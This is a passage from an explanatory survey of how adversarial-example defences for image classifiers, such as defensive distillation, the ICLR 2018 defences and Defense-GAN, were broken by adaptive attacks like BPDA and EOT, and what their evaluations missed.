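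Take a network with two labels, trained at T = 100. Suppose training has taught it to give the wrong label a probability of about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0045%. The gap between the logits after division must then be 10, so the gap before division is 1,000. At T = 1 nothing divides the gap, and the probability p of the wrong label becomes e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The slope of p with respect to the gap has size p(1 − p), which also rounds to zero. An attack that follows this slope back to the pixels finds that no pixel matters. (The 64-bit format stops near 10⁻³²⁴, so it would not help here.)

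An attacker who knows T can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax. The probability is then e⁻¹⁰ again and the slope is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is small but easy to store. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest, so any image that fools the softened copy also fools the real network. Multiplying all the logits by the same number likewise doesn't move the boundary between two labels, which lies where their logits are equal.

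The paper contained signs of the problem. Papernot and colleagues ran their software in 32-bit arithmetic and sorted 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the average size of their gradients. Eight images had average gradients below 10⁻⁴⁰ without distillation, compared with 7,908 after distillation at T = 100. 32-bit numbers lose most of their precision in that range. Papernot and colleagues took the result as evidence of a smoother network, with gradients smaller by a factor of 10³⁰. They also reported an average confidence of 81.06% on CIFAR-10 at T = 20, counting wrong answers as zero. Accuracy at that temperature was 81.39%, so the network's average confidence on the images it classified correctly was above 99%.

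### The breaks of July and August 2016

Papernot told Carlini and Wagner that the saliency-map attack in the distillation paper had used the softmax outputs, although the original attack used the logits. Carlini and Wagner kept using the softmax outputs but divided the logits by T first. They also replaced a product in the rule for choosing pixels with a sum, which helped slightly, and searched one pixel at a time instead of in pairs, which saved time. On MNIST at T = 100, the modified attack made the distilled network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The same code succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network. Carlini and Wagner called this comparison not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

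Days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported another success for the defence in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a note dated 19 July that does not mention the break. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time. But FGSM needs the same gradients that had rounded to zero, so this test had the same flaw as the first.

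In August Carlini and Wagner followed with *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the attack on raw scores described earlier, along with versions for two other distance measures. All three attacks succeeded on every image they tried from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation raised the average change the ℓ2 attack needed to produce a random wrong label from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But when they trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100, the temperature had almost no correlation (−0.05) with the distance to the nearest adversarial example found. The old saliency-map attack, run on their own networks, still failed more often as the temperature rose.

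The new attacks also refuted the robustness figure that Papernot and colleagues had reported for MNIST. They defined robustness as the average smallest change that causes a mistake, and reported a rise from 1.55% of pixels to 14.08%, or about 110 pixels. Their attack stopped at 112 pixels, so the higher figure probably reflects mostly that limit. Carlini and Wagner needed to change about 10 pixels for the easiest wrong label.

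### Adversarial examples made on another network

Some evidence against distillation came from an attack that did not require repairing the distilled network's gradients. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and others trained a substitute network on labels obtained from a target, ran FGSM on the substitute, and submitted the resulting images to the target. The March 2017 version includes a test of this method on networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when run directly on the distilled networks, but images made on the substitute fooled them at every temperature.

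The attack succeeded more often when the attacker knew less, which is a sign of gradient masking. The same test can also favour a defence. Papernot, McDaniel and their colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3, and attacks with that budget succeeded 0.91% of the time directly and 1.31% through a substitute. For a network trained with a budget of 0.15, the rates were 10.12% directly and 38.54% through a substitute. By November 2016, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a survey, had concluded that transferred examples can evade any defence that makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't correct the network's mistakes.

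Carlini and Wagner got a similar result with images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. They had to set κ, the confidence margin in their attack, to 40 for every image to transfer to a distilled network, compared with about 20 between two ordinary networks. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) later showed that the Boundary Attack, which needs only the final label and uses no gradients, also breaks distillation.

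### What the five requirements would have caught

Papernot and colleagues formally met requirement 1 by publishing the procedure and assuming an attacker with access to the trained network. They did not meet requirement 2. They wrote that if an attacker knows about the distillation, "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". They considered the existing attacks approximately optimal against any network and concluded that the defence would not start an arms race.

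The designers acknowledged that L-BFGS, FGSM or genetic algorithms might still succeed, and left those tests to future work. Running the first two in their standard form would have made the defence look even stronger, because both fail on a distilled network and the paper would have reported three failed attacks instead of one. To find the flaw, the designers would have had to adapt an attack to the defence.

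In November 2015 the defence's designers had the attack code, the weights and the value of T, which were all they needed to make that change. Their paper also states that resetting the temperature leaves the order of the labels unchanged. A designer told to break the finished network could have started from the histogram of gradients and asked why four-fifths of the images had almost none. A designer who then suspected the softmax could have repaired the attack by dividing the softmax's inputs by T.

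The designers could also have run a transfer test. They wrote in their paper that skilled attackers can train their own networks and transfer the results. They already had about 860 adversarial images from their experiments on the undistilled MNIST network, and could have fed them to the distilled network in minutes. Not all would have worked, since the attack stops altering an image as soon as the label flips. But even a 5% success rate would have been ten times that of the direct attack, which would have been a reason to look further.

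The other requirements would have helped less. A precise definition of robustness made the claim easy to refute but did not expose the flaw. The designers offered an argument from learning theory and said it was not a proof. Anyone trying to turn it into one would have had to justify returning the temperature to T = 1, the step where the reasoning fails. But nobody at the time could have proved a network of that size robust. Outside scrutiny did expose the flaw, about eight months after the preprint and two months after the conference.

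### The case that this is hindsight

The obvious repair in 2015 was to attack the logits instead of the softmax output, because their gradients do not vanish. Carlini and Wagner found that the saliency-map attack still fails after this change, because it gives equal weight to every label's score. It can reject a useful pixel because the pixel also raises the score of a label that has no chance of being predicted. Distillation makes this worse by enlarging the logits. A designer who tried the repair would have seen the attack fail again, this time without vanishing gradients, and would reasonably have trusted the defence more.

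Dividing by T makes some attacks work on distilled networks, but not FGSM, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they were "unable to explain this phenomenon". FGSM was the quickest attack to run, so a conscientious designer might well have tested the division with FGSM and reported that distillation had survived an adaptive attack.

The designers also expected tiny gradients, because they had set out to shrink them, so the result looked like success. The term "gradient masking" did not yet exist. Reviewers for a leading security conference accepted the paper.

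These points make discovery less certain but not unlikely. Of the four repairs just discussed, following the logits and FGSM with the division both fail. The other two succeed. L-BFGS, which dates from 2013, works again after the division, and so does the saliency-map attack on softmax outputs, the version the designers were already running. Someone who spent a week trying to break the network would probably have reached one of the two that work. Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, lists the choice of gradient descent first among the things the August paper got right, and gradient descent was a standard tool long before 2015.

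The designers later adopted the missing check. In May 2017 Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original and named gradient masking as a cause. Their new version keeps T at 1 throughout. To check for masking, they tested it with examples from substitute networks, and found similar error rates for direct and transferred attacks. They also reported that an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner still succeeded in a range of settings. Papernot co-wrote the 2019 evaluation guide with Carlini and colleagues.

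Reviewers were a less dependable safeguard than a determined designer. Reviewers for another security conference, Euro S&P, had complained that the August attack paper offered "no real insights", but IEEE S&P published it in 2017. In 2024, IEEE S&P accepted another defence that simple attacks could break. Carlini (2024) wrote in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the defence paper's own figures were enough to show that its evaluation was wrong.

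## Nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018

Defensive distillation is a single case, and it is well known because it failed. The closest thing to a sample comes from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine papers accepted there in 2018 that argued for robustness against white-box attacks without a proof. The results appeared in February, after the papers were accepted but before the conference took place.

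Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% when the defence was used alone. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN. The other two papers used forms of adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

Reviewers at one conference had selected these nine papers from a larger pool, so they are not a random sample, but if anything they should have been better than average. Athalye and colleagues also tested each defence under the conditions stated in its paper, so the failures are evidence against claims the designers had made.

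### Three ways to lose a gradient

Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking that follows from how a defence is built. (A network can also learn during training to send gradient-following attackers the wrong way, which Athalye and colleagues treat separately.) The study distinguishes three kinds:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. They come from operations with no useful slope, such as rounding, or from numerical errors.
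- *Stochastic gradients* change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices whenever it processes an image.
- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* come from very long computations. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, less than 10⁻³⁰ of it is left at the end. If each step doubles it, the gradient grows by a factor of 10³⁰.

Each kind has its own remedy.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, deals with shattered gradients. Suppose a defence g cleans up an image and passes it to a classifier f. The attacker runs both as normal, but replaces g with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. Since most such defences return an image close to the one they received, the simplest stand-in is a function that changes nothing and has a slope of 1. The gradient is then

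∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

One pixel is enough to show the method at work. Let the defence round the pixel's brightness to the nearest 0.1, and let the class change when the classifier receives a value above 0.55. The original pixel has x = 0.52, which rounds to 0.5, and the true gradient there is zero, as in the earlier rounding example. With a budget of 0.04 and steps of 0.02, BPDA proceeds like this:

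1. The attacker rounds 0.52 to 0.5 and sees the correct label. At 0.5 the classifier's own loss rises with brightness. Treating the rounding as having a slope of 1, the attacker brightens the pixel to 0.54.
2. This also rounds to 0.5, so the label and the slope stay the same. The attacker moves to 0.56.
3. The defence rounds 0.56 to 0.6, which is above 0.55, and the label flips.

The attacker needs the real rounding in the forward direction. Suppose the classifier's boundary lay at 0.53 instead. An attack on the classifier without rounding would succeed at 0.54 and stop, but the defence would round 0.54 to 0.5 and get the right answer. Under BPDA, the label would still be unchanged at 0.54, so the attack would continue to 0.56. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against another defence.

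Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles a randomised defence by averaging the gradients from several random draws of it and following that average. Suppose half the draws give a pixel a gradient of +3 and the other half give −1. The true average is +1, so the attacker should brighten the pixel. But PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so with one draw per step it brightens the pixel as often as it darkens it and makes no net progress. An average over ten draws has the correct sign about 95% of the time.

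Some defences adjust an image over many steps until it belongs to a set of "natural" images that a model can produce. Reparameterisation lets an attacker search within that set from the start, by writing the image as x = h(z) and varying z. If the defence g leaves these images unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker needs only the gradient of h and can skip the adjustment steps.

### Five warning signs

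Some designers break gradients without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspicious:

1. *A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.* More steps should only help, so the longer attack has probably got stuck.
2. *A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.* Defensive distillation failed this check.
3. *An attack with no size limit fails on some images.* Without a limit, an attacker could turn the picture into a different one altogether, so success should reach 100%.
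4. *Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.* The study suggests trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
5. *A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.*

According to the study, the list may not cover every case of masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to using it as a conclusive test. But some of the nine papers already contained results that matched the list.

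### The six defences that fell

The table shows the designers' own results beside the study's. Most figures are robust accuracies. The budgets differ between rows, so the rows cannot be compared with each other.

| Defence | Designers' result | After the new attack | What the designers' tests lacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | A good smooth stand-in for the encoding |
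| Input transformations | Over 60% | 0% | Averaging, and stand-ins for steps without gradients |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | No attack succeeded | About 5% | High-confidence adversarial examples |
| Stochastic activation pruning | One-step attacks only | 0% | Many steps, with averaging |
| Random resizing | 32.8% | 0% | Averaging over freshly drawn patterns |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% | A stand-in for the purification step |

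All six gaps fall under requirement 2, that someone must attack the whole system after the designers have finished it. Several designers did try to attack their own defences, but they failed and took the failure as evidence that the defences were strong.

**Thermometer encoding** replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. 0.69 gets the same code, so a small change usually doesn't alter the code, and the gradient shatters. The aim was to stop the network from behaving linearly, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linear behaviour. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

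The designers had written their own attack for the encoded inputs and trained the network against it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% figure with that attack. They then used BPDA, replacing each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, and accuracy fell to 30% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, about eight of the 256 brightness levels. Adversarial training without the encoding gives higher accuracy, probably because the encoded network had trained only against a weak attack. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy was 50% under the designers' attack and 0% under BPDA.

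The second warning sign was in the original paper, where adversarial examples made on a different, adversarially trained network cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker without access to the defended network therefore did better than one with full access. Ian Goodfellow, one of the four designers, evidently did not recognise masking in these results, although he had co-written the 2016 paper on black-box attacks that exposed it in distilled networks.

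**Input transformations** alter the image before the classifier sees it. The designers tested cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. They also proposed two new methods. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps smoothly. The other, quilting, rebuilds the image from small patches of clean images. The strongest versions kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

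The designers' white-box attacks failed, which they attributed partly to the attacker not knowing the random choices. Athalye and colleagues did not know those choices either, but they reduced accuracy to 0% at the smallest budget in the original paper and made the classifier give every image the wrong label they had chosen for it. They used EOT against cropping and rescaling, BPDA against colour reduction and JPEG, and both together against the two new methods. They add that quilting might be stronger if the attacker didn't know exactly how it worked, but under requirement 1 the attacker does know.

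**Local intrinsic dimensionality** is a statistic that describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it, measured inside the network. The defence's designers found that it was higher for adversarial images from existing attacks than for normal ones, and trained a detector on the difference. To test the detector, they added the statistic to the Carlini-Wagner attack as a penalty, and the attack never succeeded. Because that attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, its failure was the third warning sign. Athalye and colleagues traced the failure to the penalty, whose gradient depends on which images are currently the nearest neighbours. These change as the attack alters the image.

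They beat the detector with an oblivious attack, which ignores the detector's statistic. They made high-confidence adversarial examples against the ordinary classifier, and its accuracy fell to 2%. The detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Only about 5% of the adversarial images were therefore either classified correctly or caught. The attack needed only existing methods, since Carlini and Wagner had published the confidence setting in August 2016.

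The detector's designers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence. Requirement 3 also applies, because reporting a failed attempt at evasion encourages readers to assume that the paper is claiming security, and a precise statement would have made clear whether it was.

**Stochastic activation pruning** switches off some of the network's internal units at random, with odds that depend on how active each unit is, and scales up the rest to compensate. The designers tested it only with attacks that took a single gradient step. A single step can work against an ordinary network, but here it follows the gradient for one random choice of units, and the network makes a new choice on its next run. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random choices at each of many steps, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.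 They also had to fix a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode.

A random classifier may get the same image right on one run and wrong on the next. A stricter count excluded lucky attacks by treating an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.031 was still below 10%.

### Two attacks dismissed as infeasible

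**Random resizing** enlarges each image slightly by a random amount, then pads it with zeros so that it sits at a random position. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, counted 12,528 possible patterns. They recognised that the strongest attacker would consider all of them, but called this "computationally impossible" and thought such an attack might never converge.

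Instead, Xie and colleagues tested three weaker attackers. The first ignored the defence, the second attacked one fixed pattern, and the third attacked 21 fixed patterns together. When the attacker went from one pattern to 21, accuracy on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, fell from 97.4% to 62.9% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Under FGSM with its largest budget, it fell from 51.8% to 32.8%, the lowest figure they reported for the defence on that network. The test with 21 patterns used 500 images, a tenth of the full set. They took the remaining accuracy as proof that the defence worked even in this "very strong attack scenario". But given how far accuracy had fallen, an attacker with more patterns would probably do better still.

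At each step, EOT samples a few new patterns and averages their gradients, which gives roughly the right direction without trying all 12,528. It reduced accuracy to 0.0% under the strict ten-out-of-ten rule, with a smaller perturbation budget than the FGSM attack that had left accuracy at 32.8%. Xie and colleagues had calculated how much computation an exhaustive search would take and assumed that the best attack would need as much. By the same argument, MAGENTA's designers could have called their cipher secure because it had a 128-bit key.

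A public competition did not expose the flaw. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) records that random resizing, combined with adversarial training, took second place in the defence track of a contest at NIPS 2017, another leading conference. Xie and colleagues report a score of 0.924 against 156 attacks, compared with 0.773 for the same adversarially trained network without resizing. But the organisers ran the same attacks against all 107 defences, so the contest rewarded resistance to general-purpose attacks. In NIST's competitions, by contrast, anyone could study one candidate for months and design an attack for it alone.

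**PixelDefend** uses a generative model that estimates how likely each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) reasoned that adversarial examples lie in regions to which the model assigns low probability. Their defence goes through the image row by row and replaces each colour value with the most probable value close to it, then passes the result to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, they reported 46% accuracy with an ordinary classifier and 70% with an adversarially trained one.

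They described their attacks as white-box because the attacker knew the classifier's weights. But the attacks in their main results ignored the purification step, which makes them oblivious attacks in the terms used here. They did consider an attack on the whole system, and gave three reasons for thinking that it would be hard:

- They had tried it. They wrote out the purification as one long network and ran a many-step attack through it, but the gradients vanished and the attack returned the original images unchanged.
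- Gradient methods also struggled to find probable images under the generative model, so its surface seemed too rugged for an attacker to follow.
- The generative model and the classifier had been trained separately, so an image that fooled one would rarely fool the other.

They added that the attack took about ten hours for 100 images on one graphics processor.

The first two reasons explain why a gradient is hard to compute, but they don't show that adversarial examples are absent. An attack that returns its input unchanged doesn't test the defence. The third reason does suggest that adversarial examples might be rare, but Song and colleagues didn't measure how rare. As for running time, ten hours per 100 images is six minutes per image, and an attacker may need only one image. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack ten times slower doesn't make a defence more robust.

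Athalye and colleagues avoided backpropagating through PixelDefend's long purification computation by running the real purification on the forward pass and using BPDA on the backward pass. Accuracy with an ordinary classifier fell to 9%. When they paired PixelDefend with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the combination was no more robust than that network alone. Song and colleagues had promised to release their code and said they looked forward to attacks from the community, so they met requirement 5 in spirit. This attack came about four months later.

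### What was available in the autumn of 2017

BPDA had no name when the designers wrote their papers, but its simplest form was already known as the *straight-through estimator*. Researchers had used it since 2013 to train networks that contain hard steps, treating each step as if it had a slope of 1 when computing gradients. Athalye and three other researchers had described EOT in July 2017, four months before the preprint on random resizing, in a paper on making physical objects that fool a classifier.

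The designers could have found a working attack on input transformations, activation pruning and random resizing in the literature. For PixelDefend, they would have had to see that a trick for training networks could also be used to attack one. That is a smaller step than Castryck and Decru took when they applied a theorem about surfaces to SIKE. Thermometer encoding is a harder case because its designers had already built a special attack and would have had to doubt it. These cases suggest that requirement 2 needs a stopping rule. A failed attack should count in a defence's favour only after someone has explained why it failed.

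### Randomness and secret keys

Four of the broken defences relied partly or wholly on random choices: quilting and pixel-dropping (counted as one defence), activation pruning, random resizing, and Defense-GAN, which uses random starting points. An attacker who knows everything about such a defence still can't predict its next random choice. Randomness is therefore the closest thing to a key in these papers, though it serves a different purpose.

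In counter mode, the sender draws a fresh starting value for every message and can reveal it, because the secrecy comes from the key. Fresh randomness in a classifier resembles the starting value. The attacker can't know the draw in advance but can make similar draws independently, which is all that EOT requires. The defender also can't let the draws differ too much, because the classifier must recognise an ordinary image under nearly all of them. An adversarial change that works for most draws is therefore likely to exist.

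A fixed secret is closer to a real key. An attacker can't reproduce the defence without it, so neither BPDA nor EOT applies directly. But the same secret protects every image, so anyone who extracts it has broken the defence until the owner replaces it.

Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) built such a defence in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* and justified it by Kerckhoffs's principle. The defence shuffles an image's pixels into a secret order and passes them to a classifier trained on images shuffled the same way. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data and sees the classifier's answers, but does not know the key or any of the system's internal values. Taran and colleagues believed they were the first to use a cryptographic formulation, although *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018) had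 proposed a keyed detector three months earlier.

On MNIST, attacks that caused error rates of 92% to 100% on ordinary networks caused 9% to 18% on the shuffled ones. Taran and colleagues used only FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, and seem to have computed both on ordinary networks. They left gradient-free attacks to future work and did not report the obvious adaptive test of training a substitute on images shuffled with a key the attacker chooses.

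Their use of cryptography is also questionable. They wrote that no secure algorithm exists without a secret, but collision-resistant hash functions are public and keyless. They argued that nobody could guess the key by brute force. This is true, since 784 pixels have more than 10¹⁹⁰⁰ possible orders, but it rules out only one method of attack. They conceded that an attacker who could see the shuffled image would easily recover the key or apply BPDA. Each key also needs its own trained classifier, so replacing a stolen key means training another classifier.

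Later keyed defences have had mixed results. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Kupek, Pasquini and Böhme extracted bits of the key from one such network with limited effort in the white-box setting. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposed cutting the image into blocks and using a secret key to rearrange the pixels within each block. Its designers tried guessing keys, averaging gradients over 30 keys and training a substitute model, and reported that the defence withstood these attacks. In the journal version, Aprilpyone and Kiya (2021) acknowledge that the defence obfuscates gradients for anyone without the key.

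Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke it without the key. They assumed that the attacker has the classifier's weights, and proceeded in three steps:

1. Put a small trainable network where the secret shuffling used to be, and freeze the classifier behind it.
2. Train the small network until the frozen classifier labels ordinary images correctly.
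3. Run standard attacks through the two together, and submit the results to the real system.

The small network learns a way to give the classifier images it can classify, without ever learning the key. This was enough to reduce robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Other attacks without access to the key had left robust accuracy at 69% under an ℓ2 budget.

Rusu and colleagues also built a keyed defence, in which a 64-bit key controls how a small network re-encodes each image. They attacked it with 23 other networks and with their new method, and it kept 35% accuracy at a budget of 8/255. They did not claim it was robust. The defence is far from a cipher, because a wrong key to a good cipher yields nothing. With the correct key, the classifier got over 93% of ordinary images right. With 100,000 random keys it still averaged about 30%, and the best key gave 57%, where blind guessing would give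 10%.

The most recent of these keyed defences, which works on ImageNet, is described by MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*. They accept that adaptive attacks can bypass the earlier block-shuffling defence. Their version keeps the network's first and last layers secret as well as the key. Only those layers need retraining, for a single pass through the data, so the owner can replace the secret with fairly little computation. They report accuracies between 65% and 71%.

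One of their results is suspicious because the better-informed attacker did worse, much as in the second warning sign. Under the ℓ∞ budget, attacks computed on the public network, with no knowledge of the defence, left accuracy at about 65%. Attacks by someone who knew how the defence worked and retrained the layers with a guessed key left it at about 70%. A guessed key may simply be a poor guide to the real one, but the adaptive attack could also have been weak. MaungMaung and colleagues say that the defence needs further testing against adaptive attacks.

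### Adversarial training as a control

The study needed a defence that its attacks might not break, because attacks that broke every defence might be exploiting something other than obfuscated gradients. It used adversarial training as proposed by Mądry and colleagues. During training, PGD alters images to attack the current network, and the network then learns the correct labels for those images. This defence adds no component in front of the classifier and leaves the gradients available to anyone.

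The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, at which several other defences fell to 0%. Attacks succeeded on many images, but on no more than Mądry and colleagues had allowed for. Their evaluation had also tested for all five warning signs before anyone published the list. The other defence whose claim held, cascade adversarial training, first trains one network, then adds that network's adversarial examples to the training data of a second. It kept 15% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, compared with over 70% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its designers had reported 16% after running a strong attack themselves.

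Mądry and colleagues had invited the public to attack their networks, and outsiders did look for weaknesses. Athalye and colleagues cite a 2017 attack by Sharma and Chen, who measured the size of a change by adding up the changes to all the pixels instead of taking the largest. Training against ℓ∞ attacks gave only limited protection under that measure, although such attacks fall outside the declared budget. Adversarial training was also limited at the time by the computation it required, and researchers had found it difficult on a collection as large as ImageNet.

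That difficulty later eased. MaungMaung and colleagues compare their keyed defence with the three best adversarially trained ImageNet networks they knew of in 2023. These kept between 57.7% and 59.6% accuracy under a suite of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget about half that used on CIFAR-10. The best of them classified 78.9% of unaltered images correctly, so an attacker within that budget could still make it misclassify about a quarter of the images it otherwise got right.

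## Defense-GAN

Of the seven ICLR 2018 defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, only Defense-GAN kept more than half its accuracy under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) had reported up to 98.9% accuracy on MNIST against attackers who knew everything about the system. Outsiders cut the figure to 55% in February 2018, before the conference, and to 3% in July 2019. The paper's own tables already contained signs of a problem, but even specialists who knew where to look took a long time to break the defence completely.

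### Rebuilding an image from a short code

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The *generator*, G, turns a short list of random numbers into an image. This list is called a code and written z, and the space of all codes is the latent space. The second network tries to tell generated images from real ones, which forces the generator to improve. Defense-GAN trains a GAN on clean images and then handles each incoming image x as follows:

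1. Draw ten random codes (R = 10).
2. From each, take 200 steps of gradient descent (L = 200) to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance between the generated image and x.
3. Keep the code z* that comes closest.
4. Give the classifier G(z*) instead of x.

This takes about 0.7 seconds per MNIST digit on one graphics card. Mathematicians call steps 1 to 3 a projection onto the generator's *range*, the set of images it can produce.

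Defense-GAN replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce, so it works only if harmful changes move images out of the generator's range. Suppose the generator can only make two-pixel images whose pixels are equally bright, so G(z) = (z, z). If an attacker changes the image (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the closest image in the range is (0.5, 0.5), and the defence removes the change completely. If the attacker chooses (0.6, 0.6) instead, the generator can reproduce it exactly and the change reaches the classifier.

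### A lemma with no attacker in it

Samangouei and colleagues support their design with a lemma about the Wasserstein GAN, the variant they used. Under this lemma, the training game reaches its global optimum exactly when the generator produces images with the same probabilities as the real data, except on a set of measure zero, where a random draw has zero probability of landing. They also cite an earlier result that if the networks are large enough and training converges, the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one shrinks to zero.

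The lemma implies that clean images should pass through the defence almost unchanged. The designers claim nothing more for it, and only "hypothesize" that the projection also removes adversarial noise.

The lemma could not have served as a security proof. It describes an average over images drawn at random from the real data, which allows for rare images that fool the system, and an attacker is free to pick those. It also does not account for the classifier. A perfect generator could produce every real digit, including those the classifier gets wrong. If one of these is within the attacker's budget of a correctly classified digit, the attacker can submit it and the projection will leave it unchanged.

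### The argument from 200 steps

The designers' other argument was that gradient attacks would be too expensive. Each step of the projection computes

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η ∇_z ‖G(zₜ) − x‖²

where η is the step size. An attacker wants to know how the final code changes when one pixel of x changes. But x enters at every step, and every step also depends on the one before. Writing out the whole loop as one long computation, which is called *unrolling*, means applying the chain rule 200 times with large matrices. Samangouei and colleagues wrote that this "gets increasingly prohibitive for large L" and listed it among the advantages of their method.

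Like the designers of random resizing, Defense-GAN's designers had estimated the computation needed for one particular attack. An attacker only needs to know how the result changes with the input, and can learn this without retracing the defender's whole computation. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, describe two ways to do this. One is implicit differentiation, which gives the slope from the end point alone if the search has settled at a minimum, regardless of how many steps it took. They cite publications from 2007 and 2016 for this technique, but consider it too slow to repeat throughout an attack when codes are long.

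Their own method starts at z*, climbs five steps back up the slope, descends again, and differentiates through only those five steps. They prove that under mild conditions this approximates the true slope, with an error that depends on the number of steps retraced. Like BPDA, the attack needs one projection per update, but they report that it takes about half as much computation.

### What the designers' tables showed

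Samangouei and colleagues tested four classifiers, A to D, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Their white-box attacker knew the classifier, the defence and the random starting codes, which is more than requirement 1 specifies. Their black-box attacker had 150 images and could ask the target for labels. It trained a substitute network, with architecture B or E, and ran FGSM on the substitute. Both attackers had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table shows Defense-GAN's accuracy under FGSM, with the black-box results for substitute B before those for E.

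| Classifier | MNIST, white-box | MNIST, black-box | Fashion-MNIST, white-box | Fashion-MNIST, black-box |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 98.8% | 93.1%, 91.4% | 87.9% | 58.6%, 47.9% |
| B | 95.6% | 90.6%, 88.4% | 62.9% | 49.4%, 37.2% |
| C | 98.9% | 93.6%, 92.2% | 89.6% | 52.9%, 48.7% |
| D | 98.0% | 92.7%, 91.6% | 87.5% | 57.8%, 40.1% |

Black-box attacks lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks in all sixteen comparisons. An attacker with full knowledge can also run the black-box attack, so classifier A's white-box accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was at most about 48%. The paper's figure of 87.9% overstated it by at least about 40 points.

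Defense-GAN describes this pattern in its survey of earlier defences. It notes that adversarial training tends to give more robustness to white-box attacks than to black-box ones, and attributes this to gradient masking. It also describes defensive distillation as effective against white-box attacks but not against examples transferred from other networks. The paper does not apply the same test to its own results.

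A comparison with MagNet, an earlier defence, also suggests gradient masking. MagNet rebuilds the image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores it in a single pass, so gradients flow through easily. With classifier A on MNIST, Defense-GAN beat MagNet by 24 points under the black-box attack (substitute B) and by 80 points under the white-box one. Samangouei and colleagues credited the gradient-descent search with making their defence more robust than MagNet, "especially against white-box attacks", but blocked gradients would produce the same advantage.

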